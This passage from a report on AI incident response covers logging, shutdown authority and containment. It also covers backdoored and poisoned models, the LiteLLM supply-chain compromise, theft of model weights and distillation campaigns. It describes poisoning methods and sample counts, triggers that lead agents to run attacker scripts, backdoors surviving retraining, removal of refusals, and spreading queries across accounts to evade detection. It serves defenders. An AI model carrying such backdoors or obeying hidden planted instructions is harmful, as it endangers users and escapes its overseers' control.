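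Agents can generate much more log data, because the software often sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes. Storing only the new text at each step takes 0.8 megabytes. For 10,000 such tasks a day, the full logs take about 400 gigabytes and the shorter logs about 8. The shorter log is enough to rebuild each prompt if it also records where the software trimmed or summarised the history.

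How long to keep all this depends on how late incidents are discovered. Saul recommends checking that records are kept for at least the organisation's average time to detect an incident, but this is too short because many incidents take longer. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder cites cases in which 72 days, 84 days and about four months passed before an AI laboratory noticed an agent's action, notified the victim or confirmed a breach. A 30-day log would have expired by then in all three. According to Help Net Security, the US federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a full year of retrievable ones, which is a sensible starting point.

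Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping logs. A year of the insurer's logs would hold 7.3 million conversations about injuries, burglaries and bank accounts, and a breach of them would be a worse incident than most of those they help to investigate. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants saw this tension between preserving evidence and protecting the information in it, but mentions no agreed solution. Automatic redaction helps, but it can also remove evidence. If it removes every email address, investigators lose the one to which a hijacked assistant sent customers' records.

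One compromise is to encrypt the full text, restrict access to a few investigators and delete it after six months unless an incident requires keeping it. The insurer can keep versions, session identifiers and tool names for a year because they reveal less. It would then be unable to resolve some complaints made after the text is deleted, and its lawyers should agree to that limit in advance.

### Who may take the model offline

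CoSAI's framework includes a sample matrix of responsibilities. "Responsible" means doing the work and "accountable" means answering for the decision.

| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
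| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the post-mortem | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

Organisations will need to adapt the matrix, as CoSAI expects them to. It has no column for a security analyst or for the business owner, who knows what customers lose when the model stops. It also requires someone to consult the lawyers before or during a shutdown. Reaching them at night or on a weekend could take hours, so the plan should let the commander or a named deputy stop the model first and consult them afterwards.

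Saul would set the approval level for an action by its cost to the business, so that whoever approves it has the authority to accept that cost. At the insurer, the engineer on duty could have authority to suspend payments, and the commander could have authority to shut down the whole assistant. Keeping a suspect system running could require more senior approval than stopping it. That rule would be wrong for a system that is dangerous to stop, such as one that sorts emergency calls, unless staff can take over immediately.

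Brennen lists nine topics for a response policy, several of which the matrix leaves out. They include how to reproduce and verify a reported incident, when to watch an attacker instead of interrupting them, how to document who has handled the evidence, and who will revise the policy. Microsoft adds that organizations should look after their responders, who may spend days reading abusive or disturbing output. It recommends rotating them, scheduling breaks and learning from content moderation teams.

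Many organisations rent their models, so they must also agree with the vendor on who does what. CoSAI makes providers, including companies that build agents or host models, responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, infrastructure and standard guardrails. It makes customers responsible for prompts, application filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection. This division has a weakness, because customers have to detect incidents even though the vendor may hold the evidence. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) notes that AI 800-4 found the same imbalance of information and warned that it can make it unclear who is accountable.

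The Japan AI Safety Institute's book describes an invented case in which a warehouse agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods at night without authority. The developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the warehouse company lacks the logs it needs to find the cause. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents, commitments on evidence and clear lines of communication. A customer should also ask for a deadline for supplying logs, because a vendor that deletes them after 30 days, for example, might otherwise reply too late to provide them.

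### What runs while the team investigates

Brennen argues that AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. She therefore wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, stating what to do with the system during those weeks. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. Interim containment measures may then last for months, so the organisation has to be able to sustain them.

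| Interim choice | What it stops | Where it falls short | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All new outputs and actions | Users lose the service, and tasks may stay half finished | A manual process and people to run it |
| Reduced function | Harm through the disabled tool, topic or data source | The fault may affect what still runs | A separate switch for each part |
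| Human review | Errors that reviewers can recognise | It is slow, and attention fades | Reviewers, criteria and a queue |
| Older version | Faults that came with a recent change | The old version may share the fault or no longer fit other software | Saved versions that the team has tested together |

Full shutdown is the safest choice for the insurer if the assistant is sending one customer's records to another, but it can still do damage. Saul has seen customers improvise containment and cause more harm than the attacker did, for example by stopping an agent partway through a task and corrupting data that other systems relied on. If the insurer's assistant is shut down after issuing a payment but before recording it, a clerk might pay again. The shutdown procedure should include a search for unfinished work.

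If only the payments look wrong, the insurer can revoke the payment token and let the assistant keep answering questions. The Japan AI Safety Institute favours isolating the smallest faulty part in this way. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) suggests a fallback mode in which an assistant works without its document store when the store may be at fault. Service continues, but an assistant without its policy documents may invent more policy terms, so the insurer should test this mode before relying on it.

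Human review works for small volumes. Checking all 100,000 daily answers at 20 seconds each would take about 556 hours, which would require 70 people working eight-hour shifts. If the assistant makes 1,500 payments a day and each check takes a minute, four people can review them all. Reviewers can catch a payment to the wrong account, but they are less likely to notice an answer that is wrong about an obscure exclusion.

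Rolling back to an older version of the model is an attractive option when the trouble started just after an update, but it won't help if the fault lies in a document, and Saul warns that it can break services that depend on the model. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old version. The insurer should confirm how long each version will remain available and keep the prompt that goes with it.

The plan also needs conditions for ending each measure. Microsoft recommends explicit entry and exit criteria for every stage of repair. The insurer might restore unsupervised payments after reviewers have approved 3,000 in a row, which would take two days. If the payments are independent and reviewers catch every bad one, that run gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. The business owner decides whether one bad payment in 1,000 is acceptable.

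CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containing an incident, but that order is wrong when money is being lost. Revoking a token destroys no evidence, so the team can do it first, then copy the assistant's memory and document store before resetting or deleting anything. The off switch should not depend on the system it stops. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working during a failure. According to National Law Review, the October practices also call for ways to block or terminate agents quickly.

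The Japan AI Safety Institute's ideal is a system that is both highly observable and highly controllable. In its scenarios for such a system, another AI system reads the logs, finds the fault and isolates it, in one case before any person intervenes. These scenarios are invented and not backed by test results. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in forensics, and CISA's logging design treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. Automatic containment may become necessary for agents that act quickly, but people should still be able to contain them manually.

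### Exercises

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants work through an invented incident. CoSAI recommends one every quarter, with staff from different departments and a different type of scenario each time. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-play sessions. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects faked videos while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants must decide whether anyone may still rely on the tool. Saul wants machine learning engineers and business owners to take part because they know which services a containment step would break.

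CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises with companies, federal agencies and international partners. The exercises examined how participants would respond to a multi-stage AI incident, what information they could share and where their plans needed work. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. CISA offers the scenarios for others to use, but the exercises concentrated on cooperation between organisations, so a company that uses them should add questions about its own logs and who has the authority to shut its systems down.

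CoSAI also recommends technical drills, because a discussion can't show whether the off switch works. In these drills, staff analyse logs, test containment and recovery, and measure how long they take. The insurer could run its assistant in a test environment, revoke a copy of the payment token and time how long payments continue. If they continue for ten minutes because the software stores old tokens, the team can fix this before a real incident.

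No published survey appears to measure how many organisations have tested a plan for AI incidents. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures but gives no number. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese companies had set up emergency procedures for any kind of security incident, so most of them are unlikely to have rehearsed a plan for AI incidents.

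## Responding to a poisoned or backdoored model

A team that has saved old versions of its model can quickly switch back to one, but this only helps if that version is clean. An attacker may have started tampering with what the model learned months before anyone noticed, and every version saved after the tampering began may be compromised. Responders therefore need to find out when the tampering began as well as what it does.

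### How tampering reaches the weights

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can publish poisoned pages on the web without access to the developer's systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia.

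Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to teach the model a task or a way of answering. The data may come from contractors or from users' conversations, and an attacker can plant examples in either.

A company that downloads a model gets whatever its creator put into the weights, along with any changes someone made before uploading it. Unlike a hash, a digital signature shows who released the file, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. CoSAI issued a framework for signing models together with its incident response framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

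The last way in is the build pipeline, the automated steps that assemble, test and publish a system. Anyone who steals the pipeline's credentials may be able to replace the weights file or change the training code.

A backdoored model works normally until its trigger appears, so its users and testers have no reason to suspect it. It can also score normally on standard tests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of poisoned and clean models of the same size after pretraining. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

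### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against this. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

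The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

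This matters when a team cleans a dataset. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain.

But gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent.

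Hu and colleagues tested both points in October 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

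When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the file path trigger worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Even a tester who knows the trigger should therefore run each prompt many times.

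The 92.7% result took far more than 250 poisoned documents. The team says a poisoning rate 200 times lower corresponded to 2,500 documents, which implies about 500,000 at the full rate. With 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this was a single training run, and the team didn't test the file path trigger at that level. A small amount of poison can therefore plant a dangerous action in an agent, but the evidence for a reliable attack comes from training with much more.

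The number of poisoned examples needed also varies with the behaviour and the stage of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the attack tried to plant hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the run's random starting point, and the training loss, the error measure that engineers watch during training, showed no sign of the backdoor.

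### What detection can do now

A team can look for poison in the data, in the model or in the model's actions. Searching the data is hard because the poison may look like ordinary text. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective poisoned documents presented the backdoor as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent worked much less well and are easier to filter out. Souly and colleagues cite work in which the trigger and its response never appear in the training data.

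None of these studies offers a test that can show a model has no unknown backdoor. Souly and colleagues list methods for detecting backdoors and drawing out the hidden behaviour as future work.

Monitoring the agent's actions is more practical, because the agent has to do something visible for the attack to succeed. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions and checking risky commands before they run. In their experiment the malicious command always contacted the same address, so blocking that address would have stopped the attack without changing the weights. They didn't test a backdoor that composes a new command each time, and blocking one address might not stop it.

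*SilentCall* proposes a filter that classifies every tool call and sends the most serious ones to a second check that considers the context. In its test, 42.9% of calls went to the second check. Human reviewers would soon be overwhelmed by that volume, and an automated check would add cost and delay to nearly half of all calls.

### CoSAI's playbook step by step

The playbook for poisoned training data in section 4.3.1 of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) framework starts with a training file and an anomaly threshold, set at 0.85 in the sample. A script looks for shifts in the data's distribution, such as a sudden increase in one kind of document, and for anomalous labels, such as spam marked as legitimate mail. A person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns and decides whether poisoning is likely. The procedure ends there, even if the person decides that it is. *Defending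 AI Systems*, CoSAI's post introducing the framework, says every playbook includes containment and recovery steps, but this one has neither.

A responder can assemble the rest from the framework's general tables. The last column below adds what each step takes for granted.

| Step | What the team does | Clean baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Follows up complaints, strange actions and alerts about changed behaviour | A record of normal behaviour from before the poisoning |
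| Checks | Scans the data and has a person review the results | Clean data for comparison, or known poisoning patterns |
| Quarantine | Isolates the data source and the model, and keeps copies of both | None |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version of the model | A version that predates the poison |
| Retraining | Removes the bad data and trains again | A clean starting model and clean remaining data |
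| Validation | Tries to reproduce the attack and tests general performance | Results from a clean model, and the trigger |

The team should start with quarantine, since it can begin before knowing which data or versions are clean. It should stop any training job that uses the suspect source, keep the dataset and weights as evidence, and disable the model's tools or replace the model with a different one. It should also list every other model trained on the same data.

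The signals and checks in the table are less reliable than they may appear. A monitor that looks for gradual changes in output will probably miss a backdoor that no one has triggered, so the first warning may be one strange answer or a message from another victim. If the comparison data came from the same supplier, they may contain the same poison, which the scan would then treat as normal.

### Choosing a repair

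The main repairs differ mostly in what the team has to trust. The costs and delays below are rough estimates because they depend on the model's size and who trained it.

| Repair | Cost | Delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Low, though users lose later improvements | Minutes or hours if the old version is ready | The old version may contain the same poison |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Modest for fine-tuning, very high for pretraining | Days to months | The cleaning may have missed some poison |
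| Further fine-tuning | Modest | Hours or days | The backdoor may survive |
| Removal of the model | Loss of the service, or the price of a replacement | Immediate to stop, longer to replace | The replacement may have its own backdoor |

If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the team can usually roll back at once and retrain later. If it entered during pretraining, only the developer can retrain, and every version fine-tuned from that model is suspect. A company that downloaded the model is usually best off removing it and choosing one from an unrelated source.

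The evidence that further fine-tuning removes backdoors is mixed. Its appeal is that it takes little compute and keeps the model's other abilities. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that further training deactivated a backdoor in models of three sizes. The researchers planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, then trained the models on clean pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Afterwards, responses to prompts with and without the trigger received similar scores.

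Hu and colleagues also used DPO, which had almost no effect. Their file path backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts before DPO, 91.3% after it and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. According to *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), the backdoors in older work on "sleeper agents" also survived both reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave.

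Both DPO experiments drew their answer pairs from the same public collection about harmful requests, so the method alone doesn't explain why their results differed. In the experiment where DPO worked, the backdoor concerned the model's answers to harmful requests, the behavior the collection is meant to train. Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved a computer command, which has little to do with the collection. They also planted it earlier, during pretraining. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

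A team that knows the trigger can train the model further and test whether the backdoor still works. Without the trigger, the team can't tell whether further training has removed the backdoor, so it shouldn't count that training as a repair.

### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%. A team that sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the insurer's condition of 3,000 approved payments in a row was based on it.

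The rule applies only to the kind of request the team tested. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time when its trigger is present and never otherwise, and that one ordinary request in 100,000 contains the trigger. If the team draws 3,000 requests at random from its logs, the chance that none contains the trigger is 97%. The team would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary requests fail. But an attacker can put the trigger in every request, and the backdoor will work 90% of the time. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the backdoor unless one of them includes the trigger.

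If the team knows the trigger, the rule becomes useful again. Zero failures in 300 varied prompts containing the trigger put the failure rate for such prompts below about 1%. The team also needs to learn how broad the trigger is. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so testing only the path from the original complaint would have been too narrow. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor usually did not respond to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who got one character wrong could easily have concluded that the model was clean.

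### Choosing a restore point

A hypothetical software company runs a support assistant that answers 40,000 requests a day. Every two weeks the company fine-tunes the latest checkpoint on new conversations and deploys the result the same day. On June 24 a customer complains that the assistant told him to install a "repair tool" from an unknown website. His message contained an error code that the company's products never produce.

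The company takes the assistant offline and blocks the website. It then runs 300 different prompts containing the code on each saved checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | New data in that round | Bad answers in 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | The company's own conversations | 0 |
| May 18 | A contractor's first batch | 0 |
| June 1 | The contractor's second batch | 276 |
| June 15 | The company's own conversations | 271 |

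The new data for the June 15 checkpoint were clean, but it fails because the company built it on the June 1 checkpoint. The May 18 checkpoint looks like the obvious restore point because it is the most recent version that passes, and by the rule of three its failure rate for this trigger is below about 1%.

The company then searches the contractor's data for the error code and finds 700 planted conversations in the second batch, but also 400 in the first. In the *SilentCall* experiments, neither number would have been enough on its own to create a backdoor, but 1,100 often would have been. If poison from successive rounds adds up, the May 18 checkpoint is already partway to a working backdoor, and a few hundred planted conversations that the cleaning missed could complete it. The first batch may also contain a second trigger that nobody has found.

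The company should therefore restore the May 4 checkpoint, the last one from before the contractor's first delivery. When choosing a checkpoint, the date a suspect source first supplied data is a better guide than the date of the first bad answer. The May 4 checkpoint lacks seven weeks of product changes, but the company can put the most important ones in the system prompt for now.

Suppose each round of fine-tuning costs $2,500 and takes eight hours. Repeating all three rounds from the May 4 checkpoint would cost $7,500 and take 24 hours. Starting from the May 18 checkpoint would save only $2,500 and eight hours, too little to justify using a suspect checkpoint. The company should also leave out all of the contractor's data, because deleting only the conversations with the known code would leave any other trigger in place.

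The company has to decide which customers to warn separately from choosing a restore point. The June 1 checkpoint and its successor answered about 920,000 requests in 23 days. Including the period when the May 18 checkpoint was in service raises the total to 1.48 million. Searching the logs for the error code and the website is easy, so the company should search the longer period and contact everyone who received the link.

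If the May 4 checkpoint had also failed, the poison would probably have been in older data or in the base model. The company would then have had to go back further or replace the model.

### LiteLLM and the poisoned library

The software around a model can be malicious even when the weights are fine, in which case the repair is quite different. LiteLLM is a software library that applications use to send requests to models from different providers, and it contains no model of its own. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a website that imitated LiteLLM's own.

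LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build pipeline ran a security scanner called Trivy without fixing which version to use. They believe a compromised version of Trivy read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the company kept as permanent secrets in an environment that every build step shared. Datadog Security Labs places the attack in a wider campaign that had already passed through Trivy and several other targets. The campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, three days later.

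The primary accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says two hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, users would have downloaded only about 68,000 copies in 40 minutes, even if every copy was malicious, so PyPI's figure is more believable.

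The difference affects who checks their systems. If the first upload was at 10:39 UTC, as LiteLLM says, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11. But LiteLLM's published scripts for searching build records stop at 12:44 by default. A responder should search until 16:00, when the period in LiteLLM's warning ends. By then, its team and PyPI had deleted the packages.

Retraining a model would do nothing for the victims here, because the attackers had stolen their keys. Removing the library isn't enough either, since a stolen key works until its owner revokes it. An affected team should:

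1. Disconnect the affected machines and keep a copy of the evidence.
2. Search installed software, build records and container images for the two versions, including cases where another package installed LiteLLM automatically.
3. Look for a file called `litellm_init.pth` and for traffic to the two addresses that LiteLLM lists.
4. Revoke every credential that the affected machines could read, and issue new ones from a clean machine.
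5. Rebuild the machines with a verified version of the library.

LiteLLM lists replacing the secrets as the first step, and a team should start as soon as it has a clean machine to work from. Python can run a `.pth` file every time it starts, so new keys on an infected machine could be stolen too.

LiteLLM compared each of its recent releases with the corresponding source code, scanned them for signs of the attack and published a list of clean versions with their hashes. The owner of a poisoned model usually has no such list, because weights have no readable source code to compare them with. A team has to judge the weights by their history and behaviour instead.

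Some simple precautions would have protected users. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package, and a "cooldown" that blocks packages less than, say, three days old. That cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions, though PyPI warns that cooldowns can also delay urgent security fixes.

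A poisoned library can lead to poisoned weights if attackers use it to steal a key that allows changes to a model or its training data. The team should check what each stolen key could write to, review the storage logs and compare the weights' hash with one stored where the attacker couldn't reach it. If neither the weights nor the data have changed, the team has no reason to retrain. But the attacker may still have copied the weights, since that only requires read access.

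## Responding to model theft and copying

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working, so the owner may not notice for months. An outsider who can't reach the weights can still copy many of the model's abilities through distillation, which requires asking the model many questions. Questions can also extract information, such as a password in the system prompt or a patient's record in the training data.

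CoSAI's entry for model theft covers both stolen weights and copied abilities. It describes the "duplication or stealing of model weights and architecture", but its example is someone who reverse engineers a chatbot to replicate its behaviour, which doesn't require the weights. Responders should distinguish the two because a thief who has the weights no longer needs the developer's service, while someone copying the model through queries has to keep using it.

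### When the weights have left

Suppose a developer discovers that, late on a Saturday, a contractor's account read the folder holding a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 19 minutes. The team compares the storage log with the outgoing traffic log and finds that 36 gigabytes went to an unknown address.

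A transfer a quarter of the size of the weights file could still contain the whole model. Common software can shrink weights to half a byte each with some loss of quality, which would reduce this model to 35 gigabytes. If the contractor's account could run programs on a machine that held the weights, the team should assume that the thief took a complete copy. The team also needs to know which checkpoint was taken, because one saved before safety training may have few refusals for the thief to remove.

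CoSAI recommends encrypting checkpoints. This protects a stolen copy only if the thief didn't also get the key, so the team checks who used the key around the time of the theft. Encryption in storage doesn't help if the thief copied the weights from the memory of a server running the model, since the server normally has to decrypt them to run it.

Meanwhile, other staff cut off the thief's access. They disable the account, block the address and replace every credential the account could read, starting with those that give access to other models. This is the ordinary response to an intrusion, and it protects whatever the thief hasn't taken yet.

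Once a model has been stolen, the thief can run and duplicate the copy as often as he likes. The developer can ask a hosting site to remove a public copy but has no way to find private ones. The stolen copy also lacks much of the protection around a commercial model, because the filters, account checks and misuse reviews run on the developer's servers.

A stolen model keeps the refusals built into its weights, but the thief can train them away. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned examples similarly overrode refusals when a trigger was present. Raunak and Cihon mention "abliterated" models. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the weights without retraining.

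The developer therefore has to judge what the thief could do with the model once its refusals are removed. It can test this by removing the refusals from its own copy on an isolated machine and repeating its misuse tests. Hardware is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the thief, because the 35-gigabyte version would fit on a single data-centre processor. The thief can also search the copy for memorised training data, or for prompts that defeat its safeguards, without the developer seeing any of the failed attempts. The developer should watch for such prompts on the live service, since those that work on the copy may work there too.

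The developer should tell authorities about the theft early, even if reporting laws don't require it. Authorities may be able to trace whoever has the model, and they can prepare for misuse that the developer can no longer prevent. The most useful things to give them are the test results, the checkpoint's date and the address that received the file.

### Secrets drawn out through answers

When an answer appears to contain a secret, the team first checks the secret against the original record, because models also invent plausible phone numbers and passwords. The team then checks the prompt log to see whether the secret was in the system prompt or a retrieved document. If it was in neither, it probably came from the model's weights.

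A password leaked from the system prompt is easy to handle because the team can change it and remove it from the prompt. If the secret came from a document, the team corrects the access permissions and searches the logs for other users who received the same text. If the model learned the secret in training, deleting the source file doesn't remove it from the model. The team can filter the output immediately, but may have to retrain the model without the secret to remove it. In CoSAI's example of model inversion, an attacker reconstructs medical histories, which patients can't replace as they could a password.

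Token use is an unreliable sign of data theft. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026) reports that five countries' cyber agencies regard an unusual spike in it as a possible sign of theft. An attacker who rebuilds training data through thousands of queries might cause a spike, but a single answer that contains a password won't.

### How a provider recognises copying

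Developers routinely use distillation to make small models from their own large ones, but providers object when a competitor distills their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this in unusual detail from the provider's side. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Nobody would notice a single prompt like this, but Anthropic says it saw tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

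Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers against a rubric, which gives the copying laboratory scores for training its own model. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. In September 2026, US agencies added further signs of copying, including accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

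Repeated prompts and round-the-clock traffic are weak evidence of distillation on their own, because any company that builds a product on a rented model sends the same system prompt thousands of times a day, and automated services run at all hours. Links between supposedly unrelated accounts and questions that cover a subject systematically are better evidence, but distillers try to hide both. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

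### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In its February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

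OpenAI had made similar allegations to a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies reached its models through "third-party routers" and had moved on from collecting reasoning to elaborate training pipelines. Lawfare reports that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. According to ASIS International, the White House promised in an April memo to share information about such campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate.

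The numbers in September were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's totals as more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot from May to July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic alleges that some of these exchanges were customers' requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work.

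Two days before that report, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Five of them are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

All these figures come from the accusers. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but its post includes none of the underlying records. The government advisory has at least one problem with dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out.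 The list may also cover later versions of V3, though the advisory doesn't say so.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. The Chinese embassy had called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The companies have said less. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, wrote in February that CNN had asked all three for comment, but the article included no reply. Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse the American developers of training on others' data without permission. This is a fair point about consistency, but it is no defence to a charge of opening accounts under false names.

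Counting exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit varies widely. Some data from a leading model can greatly improve an ability that a laboratory has no process of its own to train, but most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data.

### What a threshold would catch

Suppose a laboratory wants a million worked answers to programming problems and expects to discard a fifth of what it collects, so it needs 1.25 million queries. If each prompt has 1,000 tokens and each answer 4,000, at assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the prompts cost $6,250 and the answers $125,000. The total of $131,250 is small for a company training large models, and the US agencies say that distillers cut their costs further by buying premium subscriptions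 in bulk.

The laboratory sends about 41,700 queries a day for 30 days. If the provider investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 a day, the laboratory can stay below the limit by spreading its queries across 42 accounts. Lowering the limit to 300 raises the number of accounts needed to 139, but the provider would also start investigating programmers whose coding agents make hundreds of calls a day.

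The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in September show how far below such a limit accounts can stay. The totals are from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The last column divides those totals evenly among the accounts, so an account active for only part of the period would have had a higher daily rate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Per account per day |
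|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Almost 3 million | 1 day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one extraction method | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | About 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 300 would have caught only the first. No usable limit would have caught Moonshot's accounts, which on average were less busy than an ordinary office worker's might be. At that rate, the laboratory in the example would need roughly 7,500 accounts, well within the size of the reseller network Anthropic described.

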